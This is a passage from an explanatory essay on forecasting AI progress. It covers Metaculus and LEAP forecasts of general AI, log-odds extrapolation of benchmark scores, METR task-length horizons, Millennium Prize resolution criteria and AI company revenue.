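| February 2025 | 2026 | | 4 April 2030 |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 19 | |
| 13 October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | 22 | October 2033 |
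| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | 24 | April 2033 |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 25 | August 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10–13 | 8 November 2030 |
| 6 December 2026 | | | 15 April 2030 |

For about eighteen months, the median Metaculus forecast for the weaker kind of general AI stayed roughly two years away. The median was December 2026 at the start of that period and had moved to about mid-2028 by June 2026.

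It is tempting to call this a crowd that never learns, but a sensible forecaster can produce the same pattern. Suppose she thinks that in any given month there is a 1 in 35 chance that somebody will run the missing test and report a pass. The chance that the question is still open after 24 months is then

(34/35)^24 ≈ 0.50,

so her median is two years away. If nothing happens for a month and she still believes in the 1 in 35, her median is again two years away, and it will go on retreating for as long as she waits. On these beliefs there was a 59% chance that the question would survive the first eighteen months, so its survival is no embarrassment to her.

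But a constant monthly chance is a strange forecast for technology. If AI is improving toward a threshold, each month of progress should shorten the expected wait. A constant chance makes more sense as a forecast of whether anyone will choose to work on an old video game, which is the trivial pathway.

Bad news about AI in 2025 could have had the same effect. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, argues that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raised hopes early that year and then disappointed. Training on mathematics and code improved their performance in those subjects, but not at tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their improvement came from letting them work on each problem for longer, and there weren't enough chips in the world to repeat that increase. The median for the stricter question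 moved later by three and a half years between February and October, so some of the weaker question's drift in 2025 was probably part of the same change of mood.

That explanation fails for the months that followed. Between 13 October 2025 and 20 June 2026, the stricter median came eight months closer, while the weaker one moved ten months further off. General pessimism about AI can't explain both changes. Neither can neglect, because forecasters who never returned to update would have held the median at a fixed date. The remaining explanation is the criteria, and a growing suspicion among forecasters that the last item would stay untested. The reasons that Metaculus users post and vote on are little help here. On the weaker question in October 2025, the two with the most votes were a war between China and Taiwan and a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna.

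In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus's weaker question moved to 3 September 2027, about a year away, and the median on the stricter question was more than two years earlier than in June. Both moved in the same direction this time, which suggests that forecasters were responding to news about AI. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, dates the change of mood to December 2025, when programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete sizeable projects unattended. He says his earlier explanation of the gloom may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. If he is right about the date, the Metaculus crowd reacted more than six months after the programmers did.

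The stricter median moved to 2033 after February 2025, but by 6 December 2026 it was back within two weeks of its February 2025 date. This swing of three and a half years was well within the crowd's own uncertainty. In February 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038, a span of more than eleven years.

Small changes in the median deserve even less attention. Longterm Wiki puts the median for the stricter question at April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and at September 2032 on 15 March, a shift of seven months in less than three weeks. Wiblin gives July 2031 for the start of 2025, more than a year earlier than either. Depending on the weeks it compared, a newspaper could have reported that general AI had come a year closer or moved a year further away.

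### Are people forecasting the list?

A checklist only works as intended if forecasters read it, and there are signs that many of them have a larger event in mind. A companion question on Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the weaker kind of general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and in the second half of 2026 the median forecast was 28.1. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the date forecast for the weaker kind, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the same site expected a system that could pass the stricter list.

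The contradiction suggests confusion but doesn't quite prove it, because medians don't add up exactly, only 357 people had answered the companion question, and a superintelligent program might in principle have no robot to build a model car with. But those 357 people probably weren't counting from the moment an AI finishes an Atari game. On another Metaculus question, about the share of Americans in work five years after general AI, 28 forecasters had a median of 39.7%, compared with roughly 60% today. They were surely imagining a system that replaces office workers, though nothing on either list requires that.

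Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* addresses the same worry. It resolves to "yes" if the market's creator does not consider the system that settles Barnett's question to be general AI. Traders gave this a 76% chance, but there were only seven of them, and the creator alone decides the outcome.

If forecasters base their answers partly on the listed feats and partly on the idea of general AI, the published median blends two dates. If they expect general AI to come after the feats, the median will be too late as a forecast of the feats and too early as a forecast of general AI. Outsiders can't tell how much each date contributes to the median.

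The list of criteria is still useful when someone announces that general AI has arrived. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts how Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". OpenAI made a similar claim, which Live Science covered in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Neither claim settled Barnett's question, which requires a developer to say that its system can meet the criteria, not just that AGI has arrived.

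### Asking what a panel will say

The third route in Barnett's checklist is a vote by a small committee, but other questions leave the whole decision to experts. The creator of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* promised to resolve it Yes if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had been reached. One user wanted to bet but refused those terms because they considered industry experts biased. The creator also hadn't said which experts had to agree, or how many.

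A proper panel-vote question fixes both problems. It specifies the voters, the date and the choices, so the organizers can count the answers and score every forecaster. Its main advantage is that it can cover things no checklist captures, such as whether progress has been fast overall. But forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as what happens in the world, which caused problems in LEAP's first survey.

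The survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and find new cancer cures on its own. Panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert estimated 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

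When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario. A share of votes is not a chance, as anyone who follows elections knows. A candidate whom the polls put at 55% may be almost certain to win. Three imaginary panelists show how far apart the two numbers can be:

| What the panelist believes | Answer for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
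|---|---|---|
| 30% will certainly choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" | 30 | 0% |
| There is a 30% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 70% chance that nobody will | 30 | 30% |
| 40% will certainly choose "rapid", 30% "moderate" and 30% "slow" | 40 | 100% |

The first two panelists give the same answer but hold quite different beliefs. The second panelist's answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalized the square of the error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, which is 30 here. If it had penalized the size of the error instead, the best answer would have been the median outcome, which is zero.

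Even the chance of coming first isn't the chance that progress will be rapid, since the panel can be wrong. Suppose a panelist thinks that 90% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it anyway if it weren't. If she gives rapid progress a probability *p*, she should answer

0.90 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 23%, that comes to 36%. To give the published answer of 23%, she would have to put the probability of rapid progress at about 4%. If she thought her colleagues would be slow to acknowledge rapid progress, with 60% choosing "rapid" if it happened and nobody choosing it otherwise, the same answer would mean she put the probability at 38%. Nothing in the survey distinguishes these panelists.

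Critics pointed this out within days, and the institute accepted it. By early December 2025 the report said the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also agreed to make clear that a scenario only had to be the best match of the three, which is a much weaker condition than coming true.

Correcting the description did not fix the data, because many panelists probably answered with a probability instead of a share. The question ran to more than three pages, most of it about the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had given a probability. The report itself had made the same mistake before it was corrected. The average of 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

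The institute's defense of the format is partly convincing. Nobody can objectively score a plain question about whether progress will be rapid, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened, and without scores there is no way to reward careful answers. Asking about colleagues also gets useful information from a stubborn panelist who will see rapid progress whatever happens. The critics replied that a survey can include an unscored question, and that readers wanted the experts' own opinion. They suggested asking for it directly and adding a scored question about the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice. This would have taken each panelist a few more minutes, which seems worthwhile to learn what the answers mean.

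Some critics also complained that even the slow scenario described something close to general AI, and that panelists had no way to answer "slower than all of these". One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower worlds as well, and that other people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. These people were reading the same text at about the same time, and if a panel is as divided over what AI can already do, it will have difficulty voting on AI's abilities in 2030.

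### LEAP's date for general AI

In LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that general AI exists. This wording produces a real probability because a majority will either agree by then or not. Under the question's definition, the system must be on sale and must outperform a worker at the 90th percentile, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

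The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. Panelists also estimated when it would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The condition "supposing that it happens" is easy to overlook, and the institute's own heading, which gives a median forecast of general AI "by 2050", leaves it out. If there is an 80% chance of a majority and half of that falls by 2050, the chance by 2050 is only 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a date late enough to include 62.5% of the cases in which it happens. That is halfway between the experts' median and their upper quartile, or about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two answers as if one person had given both.

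Metaculus' stricter question has no such condition, except that forecasters put a small probability on dates after 2199. In June 2026 its median was February 2033, which is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' headline figure and about 24 years earlier than the fairer one. LEAP's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, while the Metaculus crowd gave a 75% chance by the middle of 2041.

Differences in definition could account for the whole gap between the two forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites a large survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor. LEAP's definition is easier to meet than Barnett's in one respect, since it doesn't require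 a robot, but much harder in others. It isn't met if AI falls short in even one occupation, whereas Barnett's system could be very bad at accounting and still qualify by passing the required exams. LEAP's definition also sets a price limit. Wiblin noted in early 2026 that some AI agents for software engineering, the kind of work AI does best, cost about as much per hour as a human engineer.

The choice of crowd seems to matter less, at least within LEAP, where experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. This evidence is limited because LEAP's organizers picked both groups, whereas Metaculus forecasters volunteer, and people who volunteer to forecast general AI may well be those who expect it soon. Manifold's copy of Barnett's question, which keeps the same criteria, has shown an expected year of 2036, only a few years later than Metaculus. Part of that difference arises because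 an expected year is an average, which a few very late dates can pull upward. A different crowd therefore gave a similar answer to the same question, but it had only 23 traders, who could all look up the Metaculus forecast before betting.

Question format is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, which would cover most of the headline gap. Deciding the question by vote adds a further delay, because more than half of a panel has to be persuaded that general AI exists after it arrives. Panelists may also raise their standards as systems improve. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing this, saying that he helped write one definition and then argued from the tougher demands in one of his bets. LEAP's written definition should limit this problem, but its thresholds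 leave plenty to argue about, and the institute itself described them inconsistently. A footnote to its results describes the event as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the question.

LEAP's voting members are also bound to change long before 2050, if the panel lasts that long. A panelist who doubts that it will last has to decide whether to lower her 80% or ignore the problem, and most such panelists probably ignored it.

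Based on these figures, either the definition or the format could explain most of the gap, and the crowd probably explains less. To test this, LEAP could give half of its experts Barnett's criteria and the other half the institute's definition. The difference between the two halves would show how much of the gap is due to the definition. Comparing the experts given Barnett's criteria with Metaculus would then show how much is due to the crowd and the format together.

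## Forecasting capabilities: test scores, task lengths and milestones

General AI has no precedent, so forecasters can't use past cases to predict when it will arrive. Most other questions about AI's abilities ask for a published number, such as a test score, and forecasters can start with how fast that number has been rising. They look up the best result so far, decide which stretch of past progress to project forward, and choose a scale for the trend line. They then allow for when companies will release new models, and for the chance that nobody runs the test or publishes the result. Finally, they set a range around their estimate. Two careful forecasters can follow these steps with the same data and reach answers 36 percentage points apart.

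### Why forecasters use log-odds

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2% soon after the benchmark came out in late 2024, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A forecaster who extends a straight line through those scores, adding 38.7 points a year, would predict 79.4% for the end of 2026 and an impossible 118% for the end of 2027.

Working with odds avoids this. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 50% has odds of 1, 80% has 4, and 90% has 9. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and can rise forever without the score reaching 100%. A straight line in log-odds means the odds grow by the same factor every year. If they quadruple each year, a score of 50% becomes 80% after one year and 94% after two.

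This matches how scores tend to behave. They rise slowly while models can solve only the few easiest problems, quickly as most of the problems come within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest are left. If a model's chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between its ability and the problem's difficulty, steady growth in ability makes the log-odds of the score rise in a nearly straight line. The line bends if the problems differ greatly in difficulty.

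The scale matters most when scores are low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) blames some of his low forecasts as a LEAP panelist on failing to appreciate this. He writes that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. The odds roughly double in the first two cases and grow by less than a quarter in the third.

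### FrontierMath from two starting points

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model lifted the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Anyone measuring the progress of 2025 has to decide whether that jump belongs to the year. If it doesn't, the odds went from 0.316 (24%) to 0.686 (40.7%), a factor of 2.17. Another year at that pace gives odds of

0.686 × 2.17 = 1.49,

which is a score of 60%. If the jump does belong to 2025, the odds grew about 34-fold, and another such year gives 96%.

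| Score taken as the start of 2025 | Growth in odds during 2025 | Projection for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (o3, OpenAI's own run) | × 2.2 | 60% |
| 18.7% (o3, best run by Epoch AI) | × 3.0 | 67% |
| 2% (before o3) | × 34 | 96% |

The middle row is included because the 24% and the 40.7% came from different testers. OpenAI ran the first test, and Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, ran the last. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 never scored above 18.7%. Using one tester throughout raises the slow projection by seven points.

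The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. The steepest of the three lines reaches only about 90% by the end of that month, so even that line was slightly too low. The slowest would not have reached 94% until about the start of 2030.

Leaving o3 out was reasonable because it was an early example of a new kind of model, and a forecaster could think such a jump comes only once. But much of AI's progress has come in jumps, so a trend that leaves out the largest will usually be too slow. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast and slow trends. For FrontierMath, the log-odds midpoint between the table's top and bottom rows is 85%. A forecaster who couldn't decide between the trends should have given a range at least as wide as the table's, and the final score for 2026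 may still land above it.

These scores are comparable only if they refer to the same problems. FrontierMath's original problems fall into three tiers, and Epoch AI later added a much harder Tier 4. LEAP's question about the benchmark counts only Tiers 1–3. The AI Digest survey came before Tier 4, and its problems had the same mix of difficulty as Tiers 1–3. Todd gives the 94% as the outcome of his LEAP forecast, so it should refer to those tiers too. In autumn 2025, some LEAP panelists noted that models were solving less than 10% of Tier 4. Plotting that figure alongside the Tiers 1–3 scores would have wrongly suggested that performance had collapsed.

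### How the crowds did on test scores

Respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of the year. The starting scores below include o3's results.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Growth in odds, forecast | Growth in odds, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | | |
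| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | × 2.9 | × 1.7 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | × 3.0 | × 8.5 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | × 4.6 | × 8.2 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | × 2.1 | × 2.2 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code that the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches that of human experts. Epoch AI puts the highest possible average at about 1.82, but some respondents forecast more than that, probably because they didn't consider the limit.

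The crowd's largest error was on Cybench, where its forecast was off by 20 points. Epoch AI identified two likely causes in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some argued that the benchmark was hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, since skill at hacking invites scrutiny. They were right to consider whether companies would publish, but they gave it too much weight.

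The crowd's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but progress stopped at 81%. Respondents argued that reasoning models suit coding tasks, that companies train with this benchmark in mind, and that scores usually climb fast once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI's analyst thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the shortfall puzzling. One possible factor is that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, as separate analyses suggest, which would put the real maximum below 100%. If the maximum is 90%, the median forecast required a model to solve nearly 98% of the solvable problems. A forecaster can allow for this by dividing every score by the maximum before working out the odds. But faulty problems can't explain why progress stopped as low as 81%, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

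The forecast error on OSWorld is nearly twice as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points, but the two are about equal in odds, because seven points near the top of a scale change the odds as much as a dozen in the middle. OSWorld's scores are also the least comparable over time, because its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of them rely on live web pages.

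The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30% too low among people who entered the survey before the news about o3 and about 10% too high among those who entered after it. The overall median landed within a point of the outcome partly because it mixed the two groups. The analyst had thought 75% a reasonable forecast, since three-quarters of the problems are at undergraduate or graduate level and he expected models to solve most of those. But the tiers don't separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't. In March 2025, one of OpenAI's smaller models solved 15.6% of the problems in Tier 1, the easiest, and 5.8% of those in Tier 3, the hardest.

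Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The share of ranges that did contain it varied from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The respondents who gave ranges weren't badly overconfident about test scores, though they were fewer than half of those who answered each question. The crowd's forecasts were worse on other subjects, being much too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

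LEAP's experts expected slower progress. In the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The survey gave 19% as the best score in April 2025. To rise from 19% to 75% in that time, the odds would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, which is slower than the slowest 2025 rate in the table above. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Models passed 90% by September 2026, more than four years before the end of 2030.

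The question isn't settled, though. The criteria reproduced by Murphy and colleagues let the organizers adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that a model trained on the problems. If nobody reports a score in the year before the deadline because the benchmark is saturated, the organizers decide the answer with at least three outside experts. That is quite likely, because few testers will pay in 2030 to rerun a test that models had nearly mastered in 2026.

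In LEAP's fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

The experts' forecast of 14% was far too low, but the test is small. A commenter under the institute's report pointed out that the section had 15 problems, of which the best models had each solved one. Each problem is therefore worth nearly seven percentage points, and the experts' 14% amounts to two correct answers. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The benchmark also replaces its problems regularly,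 so a model can set the highest score partly because it was tested on an easier set. Forecasters should raise their estimates of the highest score to account for this, since bad luck can't lower a record that has already been set.

### Task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives each model more than a hundred software tasks, and it hires skilled people and times them on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it an 80% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks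 they complete.

In its eighth survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and 8.4 months remained. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the projection is

1.5 × 2^(8.4 / *d*) hours.

METR previously estimated that AI time horizons double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the organization's January 2026 update, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, which others round to four. The last column of the table starts from the record METR published on 8 May, 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

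| Doubling time | Year-end projection from 20 April | Year-end projection from 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | 12.0 hours |
| 3.6 months | 7.6 hours | 13.9 hours |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. All three are close to the slowest projection. Mythos passed the public's median three days before the survey closed and came within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had forecast six hours, near the four-month line, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

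A single new model changed the projection more than the choice of trend did. After 8 May, even the slow trend gave a longer horizon than the four-month trend had given in April. This happens because the record moves in jumps, and a survey may open just before or just after one.

The same panelists forecast when a model would reach eight hours. The median expert's year was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so a date in 2030 means one doubling every two and a half to three years. *METR Time Horizons* expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies use so much of their computing power for the newer kinds of training that they can't keep multiplying the amount, but only to its pace before 2024, which was about threefold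 a year. Few experts can have had a reason to expect progress four times slower than that, so it is more likely that they gave a cautious date without working out what it implied.

Forecasters also had to predict what METR would publish. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and the organization doesn't promise to cover every important model. In August 2026 its latest addition was still the one from 8 May, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizons. If a forecaster sees a 15% chance that METR publishes no new record before the deadline, her median falls at the 41st percentile of her curve for the next record. The 15% takes up part of the lower half, which leaves 35 of the remaining 85 points below the median.

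Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still roughly 3.6 months. He doesn't give the success rate, and METR's headline figures are usually for 50%, so the week shouldn't be used directly to answer LEAP's question, which is about the 80% horizon. If Astra's 80% horizon were a tenth of a 40-hour week, it would be four hours, above all three medians. A fifth would be eight hours, which the median expert had forecast for 2030. A fifth is plausible because METR, on the day it added Mythos, began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests that Mythos's 50% horizon was at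 least five times as long as its 80% horizon.

The update added much longer tasks, so the year-end figure and the April baseline may come from different sets. METR (2026) also changed the set in January, when it re-estimated 14 models and the values shifted, mostly within their margins of error. The 80% horizon is more sensitive to the choice of tasks than the 50% horizon. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks moved the 80% horizon more, and lowered it for most recent models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore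 more reliable than any single value, such as the one LEAP asked for.

Doublings of task length may not all be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A steadily improving model will therefore move through this range quickly, and a forecaster who fits a trend there will expect too much progress afterwards. LEAP's question starts from 1.5 hours, above this range, where difficulty rises more regularly with task length.

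A long horizon is also weak evidence that a model can do work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test from the November update in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### When a company sets the rating

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey had no trend to extrapolate when predicting OpenAI's risk ratings, because the ratings have only four levels. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same. Both ratings rose to medium. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rose from medium to high, which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance.

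Respondents had reasoned that models wouldn't devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks that was correct. But a model could also meet the definition by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and respondents underestimated that help. Their forecasts were wrong partly because they treated one way of meeting the criteria as the only way.

### Milestones with no trend line

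In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's second survey, which ran from 18 August to 15 September that year, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to do so. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their medians as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 30% or less and another quarter giving 81% or more.

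When forecasters have no trend to extend, they often begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. One Millennium Prize Problem solved in 25 years suggests a 19% chance of another solution by the end of 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helps run LEAP, rejects that calculation because the problems are much older than the prize. He estimates that they are about a century old on average. Seven problems over a hundred years make 700 problem-years with one solution, which gives a less than 5% chance that any of the six that remained would be solved by 2030. Both percentages include solutions found with or without AI.

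Mayland gave 40% for 2030, mostly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. Many of the experts with high forecasts relied on the same statement. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore or distrust it, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. They also argued that competition problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career and may require entirely new ideas.

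The skeptics underestimated what AI could do. On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Hassabis had predicted roughly the right date, but a company other than his own solved it first. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as experts in the field. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof, also found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

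Whether these proofs make the forecasts wrong depends on the question's criteria. For a Yes answer, LEAP requires credible reports by the Clay Institute that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. A panel of five mathematicians would judge whether the help was substantial. The criteria do not explicitly require the institute to have awarded the prize.

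Mayland took "solved" strictly, to mean that the Clay Institute had accepted the solution under its prize rules, which require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so he gave the 2027 question 2%. On this reading, the proofs of 2026 came too late, and even a forecaster who had foreseen both should have answered close to zero. Todd gave 7% for the same date and now calls that "woefully off". It was far too low as a forecast of what AI would do, but LEAP's question may still resolve negatively, as Todd thought likely.

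The looser reading requires only a credible report from the institute, not a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says that the problem "has apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the announcement that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "had been found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. A generous judge could accept either as a report that a solution has been found, but the first is qualified by "apparently" and the second describes somebody else's announcement. The stricter reading seems closer to what the question's writers intended, since one of them explained it that way in public. LEAP's organizers would still do well to settle the point before the end of 2027.

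The experts' median of 10% for 2027 suggests that many of them either read the criteria loosely or never looked up the two-year rule. The 20% for 2030 is hard to interpret for the same reason. One expert might have given AI a 50% chance of finding a proof in time and the Clay Institute a 40% chance of accepting it in time:

0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20.

Another forecaster might have given the proof a 20% chance and assumed it would be accepted. Both would have given the same answer to the survey, but after the events of 2026 the first should move to about 40% and the second to nearly 100%.

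On the strict reading, the 2030 date now depends on how quickly mathematicians act. A solution has to be in print by the end of 2028, and acceptance may take much longer than the minimum. More than seven years passed between publication and the award for the Poincaré conjecture, the one prize problem solved earlier. A similar delay would push acceptance of both new proofs past 2030, but it would still come well before 2040. Computer checking can establish that a proof is correct, but in its December statement the Clay Institute also asks for "rigorous human understanding" and defends an unhurried process. OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize, which leaves one fewer party to press for a decision.

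Other questions about the same milestone have different requirements. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI that works on its own and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. That question has no two-year wait, so publication in a journal could settle it well before the Clay Institute decides, provided that agents directed by several mathematicians count as "operating independently". A simpler Metaculus question, by isinlor (2020), is about whether AI will solve the next Millennium problem to be solved. The community prediction was 38% in November 2025, ten months before OpenAI's announcement.

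## Forecasting revenue, adoption and effects on society

A test score depends only on the model and the test, but revenue also depends on customers, and the effect on jobs depends on managers and governments, who may take years to respond to what a model could do at release. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, call forecasts of this kind joint forecasts, because each combines a guess about how capable AI will become with one about how fast it will spread.

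Forecasters also have less data to extrapolate. OpenAI took in only $28 million in 2022, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), so at the end of 2024 forecasters had about two years of substantial revenue to work from. AI companies usually publish a new model's test scores when they release it, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout 2025, and the public learned their revenue late, through press reports and occasional announcements.

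The two companies also count revenue differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $30, OpenAI would record $70 and Anthropic $100. Adding their figures therefore mixes two measures.

Official statistics on adoption have a similar problem. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, by the Census Bureau's count, the share of US firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The bureau then changed its method, so a trend line that runs past that autumn combines figures produced by two different methods.

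### The largest miss in the 2025 survey

Respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 forecast most benchmark scores well but underestimated revenue by nearly half. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Of the 111 usable 80% ranges that respondents gave, only 58% contained the outcome, the lowest share for any question that allowed ranges.

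One cause was an outdated starting figure. The survey page listed the companies' current total as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts annualized revenue at the end of 2024 at about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, or $6.4 billion together. The other cause was that revenue grew faster than respondents expected.

| | Implied by the forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
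|---|---|---|---|
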